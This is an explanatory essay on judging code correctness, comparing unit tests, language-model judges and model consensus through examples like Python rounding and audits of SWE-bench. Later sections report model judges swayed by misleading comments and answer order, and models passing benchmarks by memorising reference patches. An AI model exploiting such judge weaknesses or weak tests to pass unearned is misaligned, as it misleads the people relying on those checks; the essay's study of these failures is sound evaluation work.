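# Is the Code Correct? Unit Tests, Model Judges and Model Consensus Compared

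## What correct code is, and three ways to check it

A program is correct when it does what it is supposed to do. Programmers have long checked this with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made two more checks possible. Programmers can have a model read a program and judge whether it is correct, or they can check whether several models agree. The three checks often give conflicting results for the same program, and any of them can be wrong.

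The conflict would matter less if people still read most code before using it. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says automatic evaluation has become urgent because models are writing a growing volume of code. A team whose models propose thousands of changes a week cannot read them all, so some automatic check decides which changes go through and which ones a person sees. People who run programming benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, also have far more answers to grade than they could read.

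### Programs and specifications

The words "supposed to" refer to a specification: a statement of what the program must do, usually a written task description. A small one will serve as an example: "return the mean of a list of integers, rounded to the nearest integer." Given this task in the programming language Python, most models write a single expression, in which `xs` is the list:

```python
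round(sum(xs) / len(xs))
```

A specification is different from what the client had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes an intention, which is a state of somebody's mind, from a specification, which sets out requirements that a program can meet or fail to meet. It quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, for whom a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a program and its specification disagree, the program has to change. Turner grants that this is an idealisation, because people do revise specifications, for instance when they discover that the text misstates what the client wanted. Until they revise it, the text remains the standard. A client who wanted 2.5 to become 3, but wrote only "nearest integer", may receive a program that returns 2 and still meets the specification.

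Correctness also has an exact form. Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, treat programs and specifications as the same kind of mathematical object and define correctness with the ordinary subset relation. In a simplified version, let S be the set of all (input, output) pairs that the specification allows, and P the set of pairs that the program produces. The program is correct when P ⊆ S, provided that it produces some output for every input the specification covers. (Without the proviso, a program that never answers would count as correct, since the empty set is a subset of every set.)

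A specification can allow more than one correct output for the same input, since S may contain several pairs with that input. For [2, 3], the value 2.5 is as close to 2 as to 3, so on the plainest reading of "nearest integer", S contains both ([2, 3], 2) and ([2, 3], 3). Two programs that differ on [2, 3] can then both be correct. Whoever wrote the task may have had one answer in mind, but it isn't in the text. The text also doesn't cover the empty list, on which the expression above stops with a division-by-zero error.

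### What a test compares

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, typically one function, on a fixed input and compares the output with an expected result. For the rounding task, a test might check that the list [3, 4] gives the result 4. A test suite is a set of such tests, and a program normally passes the suite only if it passes every test.

Running the tests is mechanical, but supplying the expected results is hard. Software engineers call whatever supplies them a test oracle, meaning a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and the difficulty of obtaining one the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sort oracles by where the information comes from. It may come from a specification precise enough for a machine to apply, or the tester may derive it from another artefact, such as an earlier version of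 the program. An implicit oracle covers only behaviour that would be a fault in almost any program, such as a crash. Often none of these is available, and a person has to judge the output.

Some oracles don't need an expected output. Metamorphic testing, for example, checks a relation between several outputs, such as that reordering a list should leave its rounded mean unchanged. The `round` expression violates another plausible relation, that adding 1 to every member of the list should raise the result by 1, because it gives 2 for [2, 3] and 4 for [3, 4]. Anyone who includes that relation in a test suite has made a decision about how halves should round, probably without noticing.

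Benchmarks can also take expected results from the output of a reference solution, the program that the benchmark treats as correct. Every arbitrary choice in that program then becomes a requirement. If the reference solution uses `round` and returns 2 for [2, 3], a program that returns 3 fails, even if the task description gives no reason to prefer 2.

Benchmarks commonly grade with tests hidden from the model under evaluation, because a model that has the tests could write a program that only looks up the listed answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, even deleted the example inputs and outputs from task descriptions before giving them to models, to avoid exposing real tests. But when a hidden test contains a requirement missing from the description, the model has no way to learn of it.

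### Why a suite only samples

Even if every expected result is right, a test suite checks the code only on the inputs it includes. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications per second, trying each one once would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

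*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception. If a function has finitely many inputs, tests can run them all and show that it is correct. If it has infinitely many, tests can still show that it is correct for the inputs they include, but they can't cover every list of integers of any length.

How thin the sample can be becomes clear from a rival to the `round` expression, one that rounds halves up:

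```python
math.floor(sum(xs) / len(xs) + 0.5)
```

Python's `round` sends an exact half to the nearest even integer. Dickinson (2010), in *r82051*, a revision to the notes on Python 3, gives the example that `round(2.5)` returns 2, and Storchaka (2018) quotes the official documentation's rule that ties go "toward the even choice". The mean of [3, 4] is 3.5, and both programs return 4. The mean of [2, 3] is 2.5, for which `round` returns 2 and the rival returns 3. A suite can distinguish the two programs only if it includes [2, 3] or a similar list.

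Lists that separate the two programs can be rare. The programs differ only when the mean lies exactly halfway between an even integer and the next integer up. The mean of an odd number of integers is never exactly halfway between two integers, so the list must have an even number of members. For a list of n members, with n even, the programs differ exactly when the sum leaves a remainder of n/2 on division by 2n. That happens in 2,500 of the 10,000 possible lists of two integers from 0 to 99. Among lists of a hundred integers drawn at random from 0 to 199, it happens once in 200, so a suite of ten such lists has only about one chance in twenty of containing one that separates the programs.

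Measuring code coverage does not help here either. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and some safety standards for aircraft and cars require a given level of it (Tufano, Chandel and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution*). The single test [3, 4] executes every statement in both programs, so coverage is complete, but the test still does not reveal the difference between them.

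### Verdicts and agreement among models

Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the program, because someone who understands how it works can reason about all inputs at once. A model judge, a language model asked whether a program meets its specification, attempts something similar, but without the guarantee of a proof. In the set-up Jiang and colleagues describe, the judge receives the task, one or more candidate programs and an instruction to evaluate them, and it answers without running anything. It may score a single program or choose the better of two, but if it has to choose, it will pick one even when both are wrong.

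A judge is attractive because it needs no expected results. It can in principle read the word `round`, recall the rule for halves and notice the case [2, 3], even if no tester thought of it. But it can also recall the rule wrongly. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for models that score answers, includes a task whose specification does define the rule, which is to round halves away from zero. One answer uses `round` and includes a comment that Python's function follows this rule, which stopped being true in Python 3. A judge relying on the same outdated rule would approve the program, while one able to run `round(2.5)` could see the mistake.

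A weak judge is less capable than the code's author or cannot run the code. Capability is relative, so the same model may be good enough to judge a beginner's program but too weak to judge the work of a stronger model, whose remaining errors are often subtle. Jiang and colleagues caution that skill at writing code need not carry over into skill at judging it, so a judge's rank as a programmer is an imperfect guide. Being able to run the code helps, but the judge still has to think of an input worth trying.

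When one verdict is doubtful, we can ask for more. Agreement among models is called model consensus, and the term covers two different procedures. One is a panel, in which several model judges give verdicts on the same program, which are then combined, usually by vote. Land and Bikel (2026) used a variant of this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to look for wrong answer keys in benchmarks. Several strong models judged the reference answer and its main rival, and a further model merged their judgements into one label.

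Behavioural agreement compares programs by their outputs, without any verdicts. Several models write their own programs for the task, or one model writes several, and a computer runs them all on the same inputs. Programs that give the same outputs agree. Chen and colleagues use a similar method, counting two programs as agreeing when they pass exactly the same model-written tests. They acknowledge that inferring correctness from agreement requires the programs and tests to be independent samples. Incorrect programs must also tend to go wrong in different ways, so that two of them seldom agree by chance.

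A panel's vote therefore collects opinions about one piece of code, while behavioural agreement collects observations of what several programs do. Concluding that the most common output is correct takes a further inference. Suppose a specification requires halves to round up, but nine of ten models miss the rule and use `round` by default. On [2, 3], nine programs return 2 and one returns 3, so the majority is wrong. A panel reading one of the nine programs alongside the rule could catch the error, unless its members are prone to the same mistake. Both kinds of consensus are vulnerable to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several checkers or authors make on the same cases more often than chance would predict.

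### Two ways for a check to go wrong

Whatever the check, its verdict and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The program is correct | The program is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The check approves it** | Right verdict | False acceptance |
| **The check turns it down** | False rejection | Right verdict |

A false acceptance lets a bug into use, or gives a model credit on a benchmark for a wrong answer. A false rejection discards good work, or marks a model down for a correct answer. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour, and complete if it never rejects correct behaviour. They define both terms against a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they admit that nobody has one outside the most trivial cases.

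Their definitions concern individual runs of a program, so a suite can be flawed even when every test in it is faultless. If every expected result is right but the suite omits a critical input, the only possible error is false acceptance. A wrong expected result can cause both false rejection and false acceptance, since correct programs fail the test and programs with the matching mistake pass it.

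The rounding task shows how much the classification depends on the specification. The program `round(sum(xs) / len(xs))` can be tested with two suites. The short suite contains only [3, 4], with expected result 4. The long suite adds [2, 3], with expected result 3.

| Rule for halves in the specification | Right answer on [2, 3] | Is the program correct? | Short suite | Long suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
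| None | 2 or 3 | Yes | Approves, rightly | False rejection |
| Halves go up | 3 | No | False acceptance | Turns it down, rightly |
| Halves go to the even integer | 2 | Yes | Approves, rightly | False rejection |

The program and the suites are the same in every row. The long suite is right only if the specification contains a rule that rounds 2.5 to 3, even though it looks more careful than the short one. Even the word "up" is ambiguous for negative numbers. Rounding −2.5 up gives −2, while the rule in the *RM-Bench* task, which rounds away from zero, gives −3.

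HumanEval, a well-known benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, contains nearly the same puzzle. Tufano and colleagues reprint the problem, `rounded_avg`, with three of its tests. The task is to average all the integers from n through m, round "to the nearest integer" and convert the result to binary. The description gives no rule for halves, but it includes an example in which the integers from 20 through 33, whose average is 26.5, should yield 26. This rules out rounding halves up, but is consistent with both `round`, which the reference solution uses, and dropping the half.

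Two of the three tests involve halves, 365.5 and 705.5, and in both the expected result is the higher integer, which happens to be even. A program that rounds halves up therefore passes all three tests, although it contradicts the example in the description. A program that drops the half fails, although it satisfies the description and every example in it. Adjudication means settling a disputed verdict by examining a program against its specification, for instance with a concrete failing input. Here it reverses the test verdicts on both programs. The pass was a false acceptance of the program that rounds up, and the failure was a false rejection of the program that drops the half.

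## What passing or failing a test suite shows

A test suite has two error rates, the share of incorrect programs it accepts and the share of correct programs it rejects. One can be low while the other is high. In *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), model-written suites rejected 89% of incorrect programs on average but accepted only 50% of correct ones.

What a pass shows depends on who wrote the code as well as on both rates. For example, a suite that accepts 10% of incorrect programs and rejects 5% of correct ones might be run on 1,000 programs from a strong author, 800 of them correct, and 1,000 from a weak author, 200 of them correct.

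| | Strong author | Weak author |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 760 | 190 |
| Incorrect programs that pass | 20 | 80 |
| **Share of passes that are wrong** | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| Incorrect programs that fail | 180 | 720 |
| Correct programs that fail | 40 | 10 |
| **Share of failures that are wrong** | 18.2% | 1.4% |

A test result is less trustworthy when a weak author's code passes or a strong author's code fails. As models improve, mistakes in a benchmark's tests therefore cause a growing share of their remaining failures, even if nobody changes the tests.

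The numbers in the table are invented. The real values are hard to measure without a ground truth, so researchers usually look for incorrect programs among those that passed a suite, or for faulty tests in tasks that models keep failing. Much of their evidence comes from SWE-bench and benchmarks derived from it.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or change request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to produce a patch, a set of edits to that code. The reference solution and the tests both come from the developers' pull request, the proposal through which their change entered the project.

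OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark grades a patch using two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are included to catch damage to unrelated features. A patch has to pass every test in both sets.

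Most of the studies below use one of two SWE-bench subsets, Lite (300 tasks) or Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI chose the Verified tasks in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. If human review is enough to make a benchmark reliable, Verified should be reliable.

### Wrong patches that pass

Developers write tests to confirm that their own patch works, and they have no reason to anticipate every wrong patch that somebody else might submit. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces SWE-bench's false acceptances to this. A wrong patch can pass because the tests never run the faulty code, which is a coverage gap, or because they run it but don't check the requirement that the patch breaks.

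SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so it can miss damage that the project's other tests would catch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on 877 passing patches that three coding agents (systems in which a model browses, edits and runs code by itself) had written for Verified. They set aside tests of coding style and tests with unstable results, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something. One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an old format, and it failed an existing Django test, apparently because Django's decoding function could no longer read the result.

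A requirement that no test covers is harder to find, because running more of the existing tests does not help. In a task from the plotting library seaborn, the issue requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The developers' test has missing values in both inputs. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, and raised an error if the two no longer had the same length. The patch passed the developers' test, but it fails a test with a missing value in x alone.

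That extra test came from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, read the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project, decide where new tests belonged, and write them. They then ran the new tests on both the reference solution and the agent's patch, and two of them examined by hand any case where the results differed. *UTBoost* found 36 tasks with inadequate test suites, 23 of them in Lite and 26 in Verified (the two subsets overlap). Of the 599 passing patches that agents had submitted for the 23 Lite tasks, 170 (28%) were wrong. Of the 584 passing patches for the 26 Verified tasks, 92 (16%) were wrong.

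The 599 and the 584 include only patches for tasks whose tests the researchers had already found to be weak, so 28% overstates the share of all passes on SWE-bench Lite that are wrong. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on 11,041 passing patches from the whole of Verified, the tests rejected 105, or less than 1%. That figure understates the error rate, because it includes only the errors that one fairly simple method found.

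Some of the false passes came from how SWE-bench reads test results. It extracts them by searching a text log for patterns, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that this search often failed when a test's entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing the search turned 64 passes on Lite and 79 on Verified into failures. With both the new tests and the fix, 18 of 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified leaderboard changed rank. The top two agents on Verified, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

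Wang and colleagues searched further for missing requirements with PatchDiff, a tool that uses a model to compare an agent's patch with the reference solution and write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, about 30%. Running all the developers' tests had not flagged 215 of those 260 patches.

A patch can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. One of these undecided cases comes from the plotting library matplotlib. The issue describes a crash when a user saves a figure with Python's `pickle` module, which happens because the figure is attached to an on-screen canvas that Python cannot save. The agent's patch drops the canvas and leaves it empty after loading, whereas the developers' patch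 makes it accessible again, and the issue does not specify which behavior is correct.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches behaved the same as the reference in PatchDiff's tests but failed the wider developer suite, bringing the total to about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. Wang and colleagues estimate that such errors inflate the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. The 11% figure counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as incorrect would raise it to about 31%, so the result depends heavily on how one judges behaviour that the specification doesn't address. The definition used earlier favours the lower figure, because it lets a program do anything its specification allows. A maintainer who regards the project's conventions as part of the specification would arrive at a higher figure.

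### Strengthening the tests, and its side effects

The most aggressive of these checks, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, a model reads the issue, the reference solution and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message. Program analysis identifies the lines that affect the patch or are affected by it, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that no test has reached.

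In the second stage, the model writes patches that are deliberately and subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. A vote over three model verdicts decides whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution. If a wrong patch passes the stage-one tests, the model writes a new test that rejects it, and if a patch equivalent to the reference fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

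The researchers collected 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened suites, and at least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent fell to fifth place.

Most of this came from asking for more tests. The model's new tests exposed false passes in 190 tasks before the coverage and adversarial steps. Targeting lines that no test had reached raised that only to 198, while the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. As in the rounding example, getting a test to run the code was seldom the main difficulty.

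Harder tasks did not have better tests either. On SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark of the same kind, the method exposed false passes in 97 of the 150 tasks sampled.

It is less clear how many of the 2,184 rejected patches are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them enforced peculiarities of the reference solution. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying binary data, and the developers fixed it with a function that also cut the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test enforced this limit, although the issue doesn't set one. The researchers corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. When they left out the 53 tasks altogether, 1,683 rejections remained, or 15%.

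Yu, Cao and colleagues call 53 out of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu, Cao and colleagues also classified 100 rejected patches by hand and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. But every named category was a kind of error, and the exercise was not designed to count correct patches.

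In an example from Yu, Cao and colleagues, a Django issue calls for passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches omitted the conversion and passed because the developers' test used an ordinary text password. They failed a new test that used a numeric password. The researchers count the omission as a bug, and a careful programmer would probably want the conversion. But the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so someone defending the patches could argue that the new test uses an input nobody promised to support.

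The 11% and the 15 to 20% come from different agents and different extra tests, so averaging them would make no sense. In both cases, more than one in ten passes were wrong, even though engineers had screened the benchmark by hand.

### What happens after many attempts

These figures concern patches that agents submitted as final answers. Developers also let a model try a task many times and keep the first program that passes, and then even a small false acceptance rate adds up. Suppose that a task is beyond a model, so that all its attempts are wrong, and that each wrong attempt passes the suite with probability 2%. The suite catches any one attempt with probability 0.98, and it catches 100 independent attempts with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, which is about 13%. The probability of at least one false pass is therefore

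1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Ten attempts give 18%, and 35 are enough to make a false pass more likely than not.

The calculation requires the 2% to hold for the particular task, not just on average over many tasks. Suppose the model's usual mistake passes the tests every time on one task in fifty and never on the others. The average is still 2%, but making 100 attempts at each task instead of one doesn't increase the number of tasks with a false pass. Real benchmarks presumably fall between these two cases.

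Now suppose the model can solve the task, but rarely. Each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but still passing the tests. If correct programs always pass, the first program to pass is correct with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change the probability that the first one to pass is correct.

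Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on simple programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each of several models, kept those that passed the original HumanEval tests, and then ran the much larger suite of an extended version, HumanEval+. Programs from weaker models more often passed the original tests but failed the larger suite than programs from stronger models. For several of the weaker models, the share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have closed the gap.

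In the same study, when accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

The models in that experiment are old, and most of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so better models and better tests would both shrink it. The arithmetic still applies to any suite that sometimes accepts a wrong program. More generally, optimising against a fixed suite makes passing it weaker evidence that a program is correct.

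### Correct patches that fail

Adding tests can reduce false acceptances but never false rejections. Wu and colleagues note that because a patch has to pass every test, a larger suite accepts the same patches as before or fewer. A correct patch that fails an existing test will still be rejected, however many tests are added.

OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 that looked for flawed tests in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both, which made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable solver.

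In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the developers' implementation that a correct patch need not share. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for features that the task description did not mention. A further 5.1% had other problems.

The narrow example comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program, `pyreverse`, that draws diagrams of classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes with which programmers declare what type a value should have. Given a parameter declared as text, the user wanted the diagram to display `a : String`. The developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation` as part of their fix, and their tests begin by importing it:

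```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue does not mention the name `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. A patch that reads the type hints correctly in a function called `read_hint`, or in a few lines added to an existing function, solves the user's problem. But Python stops with an error at the import line, before running any test in the file, and the benchmark records a failure without having checked what the patch does.

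The wide example comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses a solution when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` did not return x = 0, which is a solution because 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

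The developers fixed this issue and two others in a single pull request, which also made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark included the description of only this issue but the tests for all three. OpenAI found that models often supplied the missing root correctly but failed tests for the other two fixes, which the description didn't mention.

Hidden names like `get_annotation` also turn up on other benchmarks. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined 98 tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found 25 with a test that relied on a name or file path that a solver could neither find in the description nor infer from it. Sections of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable sections without one. Those sections might be harder for some other reason, so Ding also took the reference solution and removed one hidden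 name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

How common the problem is seems to depend a good deal on how people build the benchmark. On four other benchmarks, Ding found it in a third or more of the tasks when the specifications were release notes or model-written summaries, and in almost none when the makers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. The problem can distort scores within individual projects without changing the ranking, as it did on SWE-Milestone.

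Correct programs also fail for more mundane reasons. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky test suites, which give different results when run repeatedly on the same program. Some occasionally failed the reference solution. The paper also found that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a benchmark of programming-competition problems, at least one solution the benchmark lists as correct failed the tests. Some of those problems allow several answers, but the tests accept only one. Others have test inputs made by automatically altering older ones, and a few of these inputs break the problem's rules, for example by supplying zero where the description specifies a positive integer.

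OpenAI's 59.4% needs the same care as UTBoost's 28%, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. A test suite's mistakes are concentrated among a strong author's failures, as in the table above. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the other 362 tasks in Verified. But it found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

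### Passing from memory

Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible to pass. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks that its reviewers considered almost hopeless. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1, information that was in Django's published release notes.

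Contamination occurs when a model sees a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because the benchmark and the projects its tasks come from are public. To check the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one Django task when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

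Remembering the developers' patch helps a model most when the tests are narrow. Suppose a test requires the name `get_annotation`. A model working only from the description might choose that name one time in twenty, while a model that remembers the patch uses it every time. The second model will pass twenty times as often, even if both understand type hints equally well.

A remembered patch may be good code, so a pass can correctly show that the program works but mislead about the model's ability. That matters to someone comparing models but not to someone who only wants working software. Wu and colleagues argue for treating contamination and weak tests separately for a similar reason. Fixing one problem leaves the other in place, because a brand-new task can have weak tests and a task with strong tests can have a solution that appeared in training. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores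 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less memorisation, although in July 2026 it judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks to be broken as well.

### When a failure settles the matter

Despite all of these objections, a failing test can show that code is incorrect. Correct code must produce the right output for every input that the specification covers, so one wrong output is enough to refute a claim of correctness. The failure must be reproducible, the input must be valid, and both sides of the dispute must accept that the expected result follows from the specification.

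Each condition excludes some of the failures above. A flaky suite's failures are not reproducible. The zeros in CodeContests are not valid inputs, and the numeric password in Django may not be one either. The 42-character limit in pytest does not follow from the issue. With `get_annotation`, no test ran, so there was no wrong output.

Checking a test failure can show either that the code is wrong or that the failure is a false alarm. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on patches for Java bugs in which 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct failed automatically generated tests. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were incorrect. The other six failures were false alarms, caused by invalid inputs and quirks of the reference solutions.

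A SymPy task that Wang and colleagues describe meets all three conditions. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also refused an ordinary point, with coordinates 1 and 2, when SymPy's automatic evaluation was switched off. An agent's patch stopped the false alarm by skipping the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off. The developers' patch repaired the check. PatchDiff produced a test that tries to create a point with the imaginary unit as a coordinate and evaluation off:

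```python
Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)
```

SymPy raises the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" with the developers' patch but creates the point with the agent's patch. Anyone can repeat this test. The check exists to refuse such input, and the user had complained only about points with real coordinates. The agent's patch is therefore wrong, even though it passed every test SWE-bench ran on it.

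## How well a single model judges code

A careful reader could have noticed the fault in the SymPy patch without running the code. A model judge tries to find faults in the same way, and it can read thousands of programs a day. Recent models judge code much better than the models of 2023 did, but their error rates still vary enormously, and some of the errors that the literature attributes to them are caused by faulty tests.

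### Forms of judging

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software engineering. A judge may see one program, a pair or a longer list. It may give a score, rank the candidates or pick the best. Some also get a reference solution to compare against. Judges also differ in whether they can run the program or only read it, which matters a good deal for code. Most of the judges below could only read it.

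Results for judges that choose between programs are hard to compare with results for judges that assess one program alone. A judge that picks the better of two programs can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a judge that sees one program has to set its own standard for approval. A developer needs the first kind of judge to choose among a model's several attempts at a task, and the second kind to decide whether to merge a single patch.

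When a model scores programs one at a time, the scores often fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Jiang and colleagues had ten open models score individual programs from 1 to 5, then compared the scores within pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. Depending on the model, 37% to 60% of the pairs were tied. QwQ-32B, one of the better judges, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in only 7%, with the rest tied. When the same model was given both programs together and had to choose, it was right 77% of the time.

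### Is checking easier than writing?

A model is not necessarily better at checking code than at writing it, even though checking can seem easier. The author has to find a method that works for every input, while a critic needs only one input on which it fails. One line was enough to expose the SymPy patch. The critic also starts with finished code and can concentrate on the parts that look suspicious.

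That argument works for rejecting a program, but to approve one, the judge has to conclude that no bad input exists, and there is usually no short way to show that. The argument also assumes that the judge will recognise a wrong output. This is easy when the task is to find the mean of [2, 3], but if the task is to find the shortest route through a large network, working out the right answer for a single input may be as hard as solving the whole problem. Jiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to write their own answer first and compare the candidates with it, so a judge that cannot solve the problem compares them with a wrong answer.

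*Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B was worse at checking code than at writing it. On a set of basic Python problems, the model wrote correct code 38.6% of the time and correct tests 18.6% of the time in one comparison. In another, the figures were 44.2% for code and 37.6% for tests. Even with improved prompting, using the model's tests to choose among its programs gave worse results than not choosing.

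A judge that only reads code also has to trace what it does, step by step, without running it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that was supposed to remember its last nine input bits by shifting them along at every tick of a clock. The code wrote eight of the bits back into the places they came from, so they never changed. Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model and one of the best judges in the study, approved the circuit and explained that the nine-bit window "holds the last nine inputs", which was what the code appeared to be meant to do.

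The judge also has to infer requirements that the specification leaves unstated, because a specification seldom lists every condition that a competent programmer would take for granted. A judge that infers none of them will miss real bugs, but inferring too much will lead it to reject correct programs for breaking rules that nobody set. Both mistakes recur in the studies below.

### Choosing the better of two programs

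The largest test of forced choice is CodeJudgeBench, in which Jiang and colleagues compared 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of candidate answers. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, and strong models from 2025 wrote the answers. Depending on the task, a judge had to pick the correct program, the correct repair of a broken program, or the correct test, meaning an input with the right expected output. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

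Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge, averaging 82% over the three tasks, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 80%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 59%, not far above guessing. Reasoning mattered more than size. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 66%, while Self-Taught-70B, nearly nine times as large and trained as a judge, averaged 56%. These results are from July 2025, and none of the models is current.

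Tests were the hardest thing to judge. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because models see fewer tests than programs in training, and because a test gives the judge less information. The second explanation fits the difficulty of checking described above. To know whether an expected output is right, the judge has to solve the problem for that input, without any code to help it.

The 82% average on pairs also falls when the judge has more programs to choose from. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but no judge did better than 44% on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which model wrote the code, and this is a problem for anyone who wants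 to use the judge to compare models.

The verdicts also changed with details that have no bearing on correctness. Reversing the order of the two answers shifted some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly steady. In the version of the study published in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues add that all the models were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, 2026) tested six kinds of superficial difference in five programming languages. Every judge was susceptible, sometimes scoring code too high and sometimes too low, and telling the judges to write test cases before scoring did not eliminate the problem.

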